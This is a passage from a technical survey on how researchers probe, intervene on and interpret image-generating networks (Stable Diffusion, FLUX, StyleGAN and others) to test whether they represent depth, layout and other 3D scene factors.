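Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, used real photographs with annotated regions, so they did not need another network's estimates. They asked seven yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions, such as whether region A is farther away than region B or whether B is the shadow of A.

They mixed noise into each photograph's latent, passed it through Stable Diffusion once, and averaged the activations over each region to get two vectors, v_A and v_B. A linear classifier then predicted yes or no from the sign of w·v + b, where v is v_A − v_B for questions where the order of the regions matters and the absolute difference |v_A − v_B| for the others. They trained each classifier on 400 photographs, used another 100 to choose the best layer and amount of noise, and tested it on between 160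 and 1,000 new ones.

Zhan and colleagues ran the same test on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which do not generate images, and on VQGAN, an older image generator. DINOv2 learns to recognise what is in pictures without labels, and OpenCLIP learns to match pictures with captions. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50.

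| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| On perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| An object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
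| Is A farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |

Stable Diffusion's near-perfect score for depth is less impressive than it looks, because Zhan and colleagues used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. Three of the four networks scored above 99. The networks' scores differ much more on the question about perpendicular planes, where Stable Diffusion clearly leads.

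The shadow score needs similar caution. Each false pair combined an object with another object's shadow. Since a shadow usually touches the object that casts it, a classifier could do well by detecting which regions are close together, without any information about the direction of the light. A classifier given only the regions' positions and sizes would show how much of the score could be explained this way, but the only baseline in the comparison is random guessing.

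The scores for material and for separated parts of one object are the lowest after those for perpendicular planes. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the network may not model these properties well, or that a linear probe may be too simple to extract them. The same layer of Stable Diffusion, in the middle of the U-Net's growing half, gave the best results for every property. The best noise level ranged from step 20 for material to step 360 for shared planes, on a scale where step 1,000 is nearly pure noise.

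### Surfaces without a fixed shape

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained a probe to predict the distance of every pixel, not just the order of two regions, in photographs of rooms where a depth camera had recorded the true distances. They saw no reason why a network should encode geometry linearly or in a single layer, so instead of a linear probe they used a small convolutional network trained on activations from several layers at once. They did not fine-tune the vision models, because good results after fine-tuning may only mean that the weights were a useful starting point.

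Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a root-mean-square depth error of 0.48 metres, and its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 83 per cent of pixels. DINOv2 did better, with 0.33 metres and 93 per cent, as did the larger version of DeiT III, a network trained only to classify pictures, with 0.39 metres. CLIP did much worse, with 0.95 metres, and its blurry depth maps seemed to reflect little more than rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Stable Diffusion came closer to DINOv2 on surface orientation, with an error of 24.7 degrees against 22.4.

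El Banani and colleagues also examined whether a network's activations stay the same when the camera moves. Without using a probe, they matched patches in one view of an object to the patches in another view with the most similar activations, then checked whether each pair showed the same physical point. For Stable Diffusion's best layer, 91 per cent of the matches were correct when the views differed by at most 30 degrees, 59 per cent between 30 and 60 degrees, 26 per cent between 60 and 90, and 11 per cent beyond that. DINOv2's accuracy was the same at the smallest angles but was still 32 per cent at the largest.

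When a chair was seen from two very different angles, matching Stable Diffusion's activations paired legs with the wrong legs and seat corners with the wrong corners. The activations seemed to combine the kind of part with its position in the image, as in "the chair leg on the right", so the match failed when the new angle put a different leg on the right. El Banani and colleagues suspect a link to the Janus problem, in which animals in 3D models built with the help of diffusion models have several faces.

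These results are consistent with each other if the information readable from Stable Diffusion's activations describes the visible surface as seen from one camera. Distance from the camera changes whenever the camera moves, so a network can encode it accurately without representing an object's shape in a form that holds for every view. However, the matching test may miss shape information that occupies only a few dimensions, because it compares whole lists of activations, which also reflect colour and position in the frame. It does show that the activations as a whole are not organised around a fixed three-dimensional shape.

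### Diffusion transformers

Depth can also be read from newer diffusion transformers, which lack the shrinking and growing grid of Stable Diffusion's older U-Nets, though most of the evidence comes from more powerful probes. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) trained decoders on activations from four layers of FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, at four noise levels, without changing the model. The root-mean-square error in depth was 0.37 metres on the photographs of rooms that El Banani and colleagues also used. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, had an error of 0.39 metres, even though its weights were adjusted for the task.

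Akarken and colleagues conclude that information about the scene is spread over the denoising process, because using only the activations from the cleanest stage raised the error from 0.37 to 0.70 metres. But the cleanest stage may be a poor choice for this network, and they do not report the error for the best single stage.

Their result is also weaker evidence of decodability than a linear probe would give. The decoders have about 36 million trainable parameters, while a linear probe for depth on one of these layers would need about 3,000. The decoders can combine information from distant parts of the picture and so compute some of the depth themselves. They also receive attention maps for the words "near" and "far", and FLUX gets a caption that a language model wrote after seeing the photograph.

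In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled for this kind of help from the probe. They trained a shallow transformer on the activations of video generators to predict depth, camera movement and the position of each visible point in a coordinate system shared by all frames. They then trained the same probe on DINOv2, which processed each frame separately, so any shared coordinates had to come from the probe. On videos of single objects, DINOv2 had a slightly lower depth error than the video generator CogVideoX (0.209 against 0.231) but a higher error for shared positions (0.559 against 0.485, on a different scale). The strongest generator, WAN2.1-14B, did better than DINOv2 on both. On videos of larger scenes, it also outperformed Fast3R, a network trained to reconstruct 3D points, although Fast3R had not been trained on that collection.

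*Geometry Forcing* (2025), however, reports that a depth decoder trained on the activations of another video diffusion model produced no meaningful geometry. Training on video evidently does not guarantee that depth can be read from a model's activations.

The most readable layers tend to lie in the middle of the network. Huang and colleagues found this in all the video generators they tested. *Seg4Diff* (2025) examined how well each layer separates the objects in a picture, and singled out layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev. A probe can therefore fail simply because it was trained on the wrong layer.

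Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, offer an explanation for why readability peaks in the middle layers. They call the rise and fall the "depth profile", where "depth" means position in the stack of layers, not distance from the camera. Their main test matches corresponding parts of similar objects in different pictures, such as the ears of two dogs. In transformers they trained themselves, they distinguish three phases: early layers separate image from noise, middle layers build an abstract description of the picture, and late layers combine all this into the output. On this account, readability falls towards the end mainly because the signal for the output drowns out the description, which is still present.

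### How much a successful probe proves

The easiest weakness to fix is the use of depth labels estimated by another model. When MiDaS supplies the labels, a good score means that the activations predict what MiDaS would estimate from the finished picture. MiDaS produces a depth map even for an impossible room, and if it relies on haze or position in the frame, a probe may succeed by finding the same cues. Stable Diffusion also passes tests that avoid this problem by using measured distances in photographs as labels. But those tests use noised photographs, whereas Chen and colleagues examined the model while it created new scenes. Because the two kinds of experiment cover different conditions, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

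The risk of accidental fits is small for the probes on Stable Diffusion. On a 16 × 16 grid, a depth probe has about 1,280 weights, while 246 training pictures provide 62,976 positions. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, so there are fewer independent examples, but the probe also had to succeed on 371 new pictures. The lower scores for material and separated parts are further evidence against accidental fits, since they show that some properties were harder to read from the activations than others.

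A control task would be a stronger test than the network with random weights that Chen and colleagues used. One could assign every kind of object an arbitrary "distance", say 2 for all chairs and 5 for all lamps, and train the same probe to predict those numbers. If the probe predicted them as well as it predicts real depth, its success on depth would show only that the activations distinguish many things, which a probe can combine into almost any label. The network with random weights cannot rule this out, because it does not distinguish chairs from lamps the way a trained network does.

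Recognition networks pose a harder problem. DINOv2 and DeiT III never produce pictures, yet their activations gave more accurate depth estimates for photographs of rooms than Stable Diffusion's did. DINOv2 may have had an advantage because its developers used the same room photographs to select its training data, but this does not explain DeiT III's result. Perhaps depth is so useful for interpreting photographs that any capable vision network learns to encode it, in which case recognition networks also meet the first criterion. El Banani and colleagues mention a more modest possibility, that these networks are simply good "image models" whose features happen to suffice for visible surfaces. Either way, readable depth is not unique to generators and cannot explain how they draw.

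A probe cannot distinguish a representation of distance from a representation of some dependable combination of cues, such as haze and apparent size. The probes do show that Stable Diffusion's activations correlate reliably with the visible layout of ordinary scenes, and that this information is much easier to read from them than from the autoencoder.

Being able to read that information from the activations does not show that the network needs it, as one of Meng and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They call the readable description of the image "only a by-product" of predicting the training target, meaning that training does not aim at it directly, but they also say that the late layers use it to compute the output. Each layer of their transformers has an attention part and a part that processes every token separately. Switching off the second part in the early layers removed information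 that the network needed, raising the prediction error from 0.385 to 0.418, but it also made the activations easier to read, since matching between pictures improved.

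## Second criterion: the model uses those variables to make the image

A scene variable that a probe can read may have no effect on the picture, because later layers may not use it. For example, FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of the FLUX diffusion transformer, encoded negation in its prompts, but the negation had almost no influence on its images. On prompts such as "a room without a cat", it left out the cat in only 8.75 per cent of images. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found activations in the text-processing part of the network that responded to "without" and to words for emptiness. Amplifying them raised the share of images without a cat only to 12.5 per cent, while suppressing the activations for the cat itself removed it from all 80 images.

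Establishing use therefore requires an intervention on the variable. Use is partial if the picture follows the change in some respects, and complete if it follows in every respect that depends on the variable. (This is a weaker demand than causal completeness in Li and colleagues' sense.)

An object's distance affects many parts of an image. Suppose a camera photographs a chair two metres away on a level floor. Moving the chair back to four metres halves both its height in the image and how far its base appears below the horizon. A table at three metres, which used to be behind the chair, can now hide part of it. The chair's shadow moves with it, and if the lens is still focused at two metres, the chair blurs. If a network made complete use of distance, changing only the chair's distance in its activations would produce all of these effects. If the change only shrank the chair, the network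 would be making partial use of distance.

### Moving the main object

Chen and colleagues ran such interventions on Stable Diffusion, using the probes they had already trained to find the main object and the depth map. They edited the main object's position as follows:

1. They took a test picture with its prompt, its starting noise and the mask that outlined its main object.
2. They shifted the mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide.
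3. They generated the picture again from the same prompt and noise, but paused at a chosen self-attention layer.
4. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the layer's activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted mask.
5. They put the adjusted activations back and resumed denoising, repeating the edit at each chosen layer and step.

The adjustment in step 4 works like training, except that it changes the activations and not the weights. If L is the error of the probe's prediction against the shifted mask, the basic update at each position p is

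z(p) ← z(p) − η · ∂L/∂z(p)

where η is a small step size. Five shifted masks for each of 371 pictures gave 1,855 runs. For the depth version, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and filled the gap by repeating the values at its edge. The outside networks TRACER and MiDaS then measured where the main object was in the new pictures and how depth was arranged.

| Edited variable | Layers changed | Steps changed, out of 15 | Match with the new target (median) | Original picture's match with that target (median) |
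|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main object's mask | Self-attention in the growing half of the U-Net | First 5 | Dice 0.69 | Dice 0.46 |
| Depth map | All self-attention | First 3 | Error 0.63 | Error 1.02 |

The original pictures already scored 0.46 because many main objects are large enough to overlap their own shifted masks. The edit closed a little under half of the gap between that score and a perfect 1. The depth edit cut the error by 38 per cent. Chen and colleagues also moved the mask in stages to make a motorbike travel across a series of otherwise similar pictures.

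Edits late in the process could not move the object. Continuing the mask edit beyond the fifth step changed almost nothing, and three steps were enough for the depth edit. This fits the earlier finding that the probes' accuracy levelled off at about step 5.

In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues changed an object's distance. They first copied the main object's depth values to another place in the depth map, and a second object appeared there in the picture. They then increased the copy's distance in stages, and the new object receded. In two of the published examples it also became blurred, and in another it became smaller. The smaller size is weak evidence, because they had already shrunk the object by hand in the target map to keep the perspective correct. The blur is more interesting, because a depth map doesn't specify blur. But these are a few selected pictures, and there is no score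 for the whole test set because each target map needed manual work.

### What else the edit may have changed

The main depth result is weaker evidence about distance than it appears. Shifting a whole depth map is roughly like turning a camera, in that everything moves across the frame but nothing gets nearer or farther. The shift also moves every outline in the map, so a network that used the edited activations only to place shapes would lower the depth error too. The 1,855 depth runs therefore show that the activations control the two-dimensional layout, and only the added-object test provides evidence about distance.

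A better version of the experiment is also hard to design with the same probes. Because an object's height in the picture depends on H/Z, doubling the depth values inside a chair's outline describes a chair twice as large and twice as far away. A network could draw that scene correctly without changing the outline, which is why Chen and colleagues had to shrink the added object themselves. To test whether size in the picture follows distance, an experimenter needs to change the distance without fixing the outline, and that is possible only if the network encodes the two separately enough.

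The edit may also change more than the model's representation of depth. For a linear depth probe with weights w, the gradient at each position is a multiple of w, so the basic update would move the activations only along w. That direction may combine depth with features that accompany it in photographs, such as sharpness or being the main subject. Chen and colleagues also used Adam, a common optimisation method that rescales the update for each activation separately, so it tends to move all of them by similar amounts, including those to which the probe gives little weight.

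Edits may also push activations outside the range that occurs in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which all normal activations lie within a circle of radius r. If an edit combines the first coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point, the result is (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. They found that several common kinds of edit pushed language models' activations away from their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network never normally uses and that happens to produce the expected output.

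Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this can happen by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successful edits found by optimisation worked mainly through the planted pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway. Measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones did not reliably identify these cases. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits showed signs of the problem. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of the successful edits from one restricted search on a grammar task were suspect.

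Chen and colleagues also used optimisation to find their edits in Stable Diffusion, but they optimised the probe's prediction and looked at the picture only afterwards. In the experiments of Liu and Chen, the optimiser searched for whatever produced the right answer, so it favoured any pathway that worked. The procedure Chen and colleagues used could still activate an unusual pathway by accident, but it did not select for one.

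### Comparing with random directions

One safeguard is to make a change of the same kind in a random direction. If that has the same effect, the result reflects general disturbance and not the variable in question. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used this control on a vision transformer trained to classify pictures. A linear probe estimated the distance of each patch from 768 activations. Sanghavi then erased the probe's direction from the activations h:

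h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Erasing the probe's direction at layer 5 raised the average depth error from 0.88 to 2.29 metres. Erasing a random direction instead left the error at 0.87 metres, averaged over ten such directions. Across all layers, erasing the probe's direction raised the error by 49 to 165 per cent. Erasing random directions hardly changed the error, except before the first layer, where it rose by about 9 per cent.

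The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction the probe uses, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768 = 0.036. Erasing it therefore removes almost nothing that the probe uses. A stricter control would erase directions along which activations vary just as much on real pictures, such as those a colour probe uses.

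The experiment also used the probe itself to measure the effect of erasing the probe's direction. Sanghavi acknowledges that this shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the network uses depth to classify pictures. An experiment on an image generator can avoid this problem by measuring the effect in the finished picture. Chen and colleagues did so, but they compared the edited picture with the unedited one, not with the result of a random edit of equal strength. Such a random edit, made in the area of the shifted mask, would have shown whether any disturbance there moves the main object to that area. Damage alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the edited pictures followed five different targets each, but the results don't show which variable the edit changed.

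A second experiment by Sanghavi shows why a failed intervention is not conclusive either. Replacing only the depth component at layer 8 with another picture's shifted the probe's estimates, but the effect fell to 76 per cent one layer later and to 18 per cent by layer 12. After the same replacement at layer 1, only 12 per cent of the effect remained at layer 2. Later layers apparently recomputed depth from the rest of the activations. If image generators do the same, an edit at one layer may fail even though the network uses depth. That could be why the depth edit in Stable Diffusion worked better when applied to all the self-attention layers.

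### Steering layout with sparse features

Probes find only the variables a researcher labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, usually called features, and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained such autoencoders on the version of Stable Diffusion that Chen and colleagues had studied. Each vector of 1,280 activations became a combination of 10 or 20 features out of 5,120. Tinaz and colleagues labelled a feature "dog", for example, if the regions where it was active matched those where other vision networks detected dogs.

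They then tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. If Δ(p) is what a chosen block of the U-Net adds to the activations at position p, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the directions of the features for that object, the edit is

Δ′(p) = Δ(p) + β · (f₁ + f₂ + …) inside the chosen quarter
Δ′(p) = Δ(p) − (f₁ + f₂ + …) elsewhere

where β sets the strength. Over ten kinds of object, early edits put the object in the intended quarter 80 per cent of the time. Edits in the middle of denoising succeeded 35 per cent of the time and final edits 23 per cent, when chance alone would give 25.

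The layout, by contrast, became easier to read from the activations in later steps. At the first of 50 steps, the area shared by the predicted masks and the objects in the finished picture was only about 0.26 of their combined area. By the middle of the process, the predictions were much better and close to their final accuracy. The layout was thus easiest to read when changing it in the activations no longer had any effect. This is probably because the latent already contains the layout by then, so each pass through the network recovers it from the input. A good probe score at a late step is therefore not evidence that the network still uses those activations to place objects.

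The comparison between stages is not perfectly fair, because Tinaz and colleagues used an edit strength of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. But the middle edits visibly distorted the pictures, so they were not simply too weak. One that was meant to move a book turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book and left the original book where it was. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edits needed so much strength because the U-Net's shortcut connections and the prompt-free run used for guidance both bypass the edited block. Such strong edits are also more likely to push the activations out of their normal range.

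### Tracing circuits in FLUX.1

A more ambitious approach is to trace how one feature produces another. In the first 19 layers of FLUX.1 [schnell], text and image tokens have separate weights and exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues took 16 of these layers and, for each kind of token, trained a transcoder, a wide network that imitates the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, few of which are active at once. With the attention weights and the scaling of activations held at the values they had for a given prompt, the link between features becomes linear:

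contribution to a later feature = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the path between them

The later feature's value before its threshold is the sum of all such contributions, those of the original inputs and those of the transcoders' errors, plus a constant. The largest contributions form a graph of candidate causes, which explains one feature on one prompt rather than a whole picture. For features in the image part, the earlier features in the simplified graph account for only 46 per cent of the total, and various errors for 30 per cent. Mazur and colleagues therefore tested the candidates by changing features during generation.

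Their evaluation was unusually careful for this kind of work. Across ten experiments, people judged 4,099 pairs of pictures, each made up of an edited picture and the original from the same starting noise. They answered a fixed question about each pair without knowing what the edit was. Five of the experiments, including the one on placement, had three raters, who agreed well (0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The other five had one rater each.

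For placement, Mazur and colleagues found one feature for the word "left" and another for "right", whichever object the word referred to. They used prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right". Amplifying "right" and suppressing "left" at a strength of 10 put the red object in the right half of 85 per cent of pictures, compared with 39 per cent when they only suppressed "left". The reverse edit, which matched the arrangement already in the prompt, did not change 97.5 per cent of pictures. The range of useful strengths was narrow. At 3, the edit did almost nothing, and at 30 it made 59 of 80 pictures unrecognisable.

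These features are in the text part of the network, so editing them resembles changing a word in the prompt. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable features for position in the image part. The network must somehow convert "right" into a place on the canvas, but their experiment does not show what form this conversion takes. They also tested when the text matters by suppressing the text features for a cat at different denoising steps. Suppressing them during the first two of the four steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. The timing matches that in Stable Diffusion, even though the architectures are very different.

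An experiment on counting shows that an edit can influence the number of objects in a picture without setting it exactly. On prompts that asked for five objects, the unedited pictures contained 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three", "four", "five" and "seven" produced averages of 4.33, 5.49, 6.44 and 8.05. Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but none of the averages matched the number amplified.

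The result closest to a property of the scene concerns reflections. One image feature in layer 11 and another in layer 12 were active on reflections in water or mirrors but not on the reflected objects. Suppressing the layer 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of those. With the layer 12 feature, the surface stayed intact in only 18 of 48. As a control, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two layer 11 features that the graph ranked as unimportant, at the same strength, and none of the 85 pictures changed. This control is stricter than suppressing a random direction because the network does activate these features. The count of 44 is uncertain because it comes from one rater and a vision-language model found only 16. The feature may also control only the painting of reflections. To show that the network relates reflections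 to the scene, an edit would have to move an object and make its reflection move with it.

### Equal accuracy from different circuits

In large models, researchers can trace only parts of the process that turns a prompt into a picture. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers on 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". Some models received the caption as a fixed random vector for each word plus a code for the word's place in the sentence. Others used T5, a language model whose vector for each word also reflects the rest of the sentence. On captions in the trained format, the largest random-vector model placed the shapes correctly in 84 per cent of pictures, and the largest T5 model did so in 81 per cent.

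With random word vectors, the transformer did this in two stages. An attention head in layer 2 (one of the layer's several parallel attention computations) matched relation words with positions on the canvas. For "above", the match was strongest at the top and faded smoothly towards the bottom. This marked where the first shape should go. A head in layer 4 then used the mark to direct the right shape word to those positions. Removing the first head's access to the relation words cut placement accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent in that test, and removing the second head's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. Other heads had little effect. When Wang and colleagues fed the first head's output directly into the second, along with the position codes, the second head selected the word "square" at the marked positions. Without that output, it showed no clear preference.

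The transformers trained with T5 instead got the relation from the second shape word, because T5 had already mixed it into that word's vector. Blocking the relation words hardly affected these transformers, but blocking the second shape word cut the accuracy of shapes and placement by 50 per cent. Subtracting the component for "lower left" from that word's vector and adding three times the component for "lower right" moved the shapes accordingly, without changing their form or colour.

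Adding the word "the" before the second shape cut placement accuracy from 81 to 50 per cent with T5, but accuracy with random vectors stayed at about 86 per cent. The extra word had shifted the second shape word's vector towards "lower left", and the shapes in the images moved the same way. This supports Li and colleagues against those who judge a model by its results alone, because the two transformers were almost equally accurate on familiar captions, and their internal mechanisms explained which one would fail on new ones.

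Both transformers use a variable to place objects, but only on a flat canvas. The training captions also described overlapping shapes as "in front of" or "behind" one another, but the tests covered only the eight relations within the picture plane. Tracing how such a model decides which shape hides the other would be a simple first step towards studying how it uses distance. It is less clear whether large generators contain similar circuits. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model of the same general design, and found that it placed only 8 of 30 object pairs with any real success. They identified a few heads associated with position, but did not test them by intervention.

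### What depth training adds to an editor

Another kind of evidence comes from adding depth to a model's training. In *StitchEdit*, Guo and Xu (2026) started with Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion transformer that edits pictures from written requests. They first trained a small add-on to the network to produce depth maps, using three million pictures with known depth. They then trained it further on 10,000 pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, such as moving an object, changing which objects hide others, or changing the viewpoint.

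The main score is the correlation between the depth maps of the edited picture and a target picture, and a perfect match would score 1.

| Version of the editor | Depth correlation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.71 |
| Trained on the editing pairs only | 0.70 |
| Trained on depth, then on the editing pairs, equally in all layers | 0.80 |
| The same, with a random learning rate for each layer | 0.83 |
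| The same, mainly in the layers where the two tasks agree | 0.92 |

To choose those layers, Guo and Xu compared the weight changes that would improve editing with those that would improve depth estimation. The two were nearly the same in about the first 20 of the 60 layers. From layer 45 onwards they conflicted, so changes that improved editing made depth estimation worse.

The gain suggests that the unchanged editor made incomplete use of depth. If it had already worked out how each edit should change the distances, and drawn the picture accordingly, extra training on depth should have helped little. The editing pairs alone brought no improvement, so they can't explain the gain by themselves. The average depth error fell from 12.2 to 5.4 per cent of the true distance after the depth training. We can't tell from these results whether the training made existing depth information easier to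 access, as Guo and Xu believe, or whether the three million depth maps taught the network something new.

One of their comparisons narrows this down a little. When they gave the editor the target picture's depth map through an additional trained network, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.72 when they gave it the original picture's depth map. So with some training, the editor could draw a picture to fit the right depth map. Working out the new depth map from the request seems to be harder.

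The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The test has 150 cases, each version was trained once, and the target pictures came from another image generator, Nano-Banana. Guo and Xu produced the target depth maps with their own depth-trained model, from which they developed their best editor. They did not try an equally long first stage of training on something other than depth, such as outlines, which might also have helped. A more direct test would alter the depth readable from the unchanged editor's activations mid-edit and check whether the sizes and overlaps in the picture change to match.

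## Third criterion: scenes are compressed into a few separate factors

The third criterion requires a network to store a scene as a few reusable quantities, called generative factors, along with a rule for combining them into a picture. A factor is reusable if changing it has the same effect whatever values the others have. A network that has learned every arrangement of furniture as a separate case does not meet this criterion, even if it uses depth to place a chair.

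### Three numbers and one rule

In the example of the pole and its shadow, suppose the sun's distance l1, its height h1 above the pole's top and the pole's height h2 can each take ten values, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 scenes. A network without the rule l2 = l1 × h2 / h1 has to memorise 1,000 shadow lengths, while one with the rule can compute the shadow's length l2 from the other three numbers. If the ground can also slope at ten different angles, there are 10,000 lengths to memorise, but the second network needs only one more number and a slightly longer rule.

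Information theory measures this economy by description length, the number of bits it takes to write down a body of data:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

At 10 bits per shadow length, the table takes 10,000 bits, while a short program for the formula might take a few hundred. Either way, specifying which of the 1,000 scenes a picture shows takes about 10 more bits. The formula therefore shortens the model but not the description of each picture, and it does so only when there are enough scenes. For five pictures, a list of five shadow lengths is shorter than the formula.

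A network can compress the data without separating the factors. Suppose it stores a = l1 + h1 and b = l1 − h1 in place of l1 and h1. It still has three numbers and one rule, l2 = h2 × (a + b) / (a − b), so the description is almost as short. But the factors are entangled, because changing the sun's height, h1, changes both a and b. With l1 = 4, raising the sun from 2 to 4 changes a from 6 to 8 and b from 2 to 0. A network could also keep l1, h1 and h2 in separate coordinates but use them to look up the shadow in a table of 1,000 entries, in which case it would have memorised how the factors combine.

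Experiments mostly test separation, by searching for semantic directions. The researcher adds a multiple of a fixed vector n to an internal code z,

z′ = z + α · n

and checks whether one recognisable property of the picture changes as α grows while the rest stays the same.

### Short codes in generative adversarial networks

This method comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture in a single pass. The discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from photographs, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. In StyleGAN, a widely studied GAN, a small network converts z into another list, w, which feeds into every layer of the generator. Each list has 512 numbers, while a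 picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million. Apart from some random noise for fine detail, those 512 numbers determine the whole picture. A GAN's design therefore ensures compression, but it does not guarantee that the numbers represent the scene's factors separately.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for separate objects in the generator's middle layers. They point out that a layer's activations must contain information about every visible object, because the later layers draw the picture from them, so what matters is how the network encodes it. Each layer has hundreds of units, and each unit produces a map over the picture. Bau and colleagues compared the areas where a unit was active with the areas that another network had labelled as tables, trees or sofas. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of many materials, shapes and viewpoints,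 although the overlap was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then forced sets of units on and off and measured

effect on trees = area of trees with the units on − area of trees with the units off

In a network that generates images of churches, switching off the units for trees removed trees but left the buildings in place. Switching off more of these units removed more trees. Trees and buildings are therefore largely separate in this network, but each kind of object takes many units. In one layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or their parts. Also, "tree" is a category of object, while a generative factor would be something like the tree's height or distance.

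In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) searched for directions in z and w. They generated 500,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each property, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and found the flat boundary that best separated the two groups of codes. The direction n is perpendicular to that boundary.

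Moving along the age direction made faces look older but also changed other attributes. In the earlier Progressive GAN, the edit raised the age score by 0.50 and moved the gender score towards "male" by 0.35. In StyleGAN's w, it raised the age score by 0.54, the gender score by only 0.03 and the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Shen and colleagues traced such side effects to the training photographs, in which older people are more often men and more often wear glasses. In Progressive GAN, the attributes were correlated in similar ways in the training photographs and the generated faces, and the angles between the attributes' directions showed a similar pattern.

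A simple projection reduces these side effects. If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, both of length 1, then

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

is an age direction with the gender component removed. Editing along it aged faces in Progressive GAN without making them more masculine. But the researchers' labels supplied this separation, so its success does not show that the network had made it. In StyleGAN's w, nearly all the directions were already at right angles, yet ageing a face still tended to add glasses. Right angles between directions therefore do not guarantee separate effects in the picture.

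The pose direction is better evidence of a reusable quantity, because it could turn faces to profile even though the training set had few extreme poses. However, Shen and colleagues used the same method on 4,000 hand-labelled faulty pictures and found a direction for picture quality, which is not a property of any scene.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions without labels by sampling many values of w and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the samples vary most. People then looked at the results and named the directions. Large changes in viewpoint and geometry occurred only in the first 20 components, and 100 of the 512 were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components for a cat and randomised the other 504, its pose stayed roughly the same while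 its fur and background changed. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect, so the separation of pose from appearance depended on which directions were fixed.

Individual components did not always isolate one property. One changed both head rotation and gender, although applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Making a car "sportier" also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. An edit that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children, and no combination of edits produced a "masculine child". A few quantities account for most of the variation in StyleGAN's pictures, but the effect of changing one can depend on the values of others.

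Another kind of direction changes the type of image the generator produces. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023), Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem found that adding a single offset, d, to the code of any generated room made StyleGAN produce that room's depth map. Other offsets produced maps of surface orientation, shading or albedo (a surface's colour without the effects of light). To find each offset, they kept StyleGAN's weights fixed and adjusted the offset until the outputs for about 2,000 scenes matched the maps that another network estimated from the ordinary pictures.

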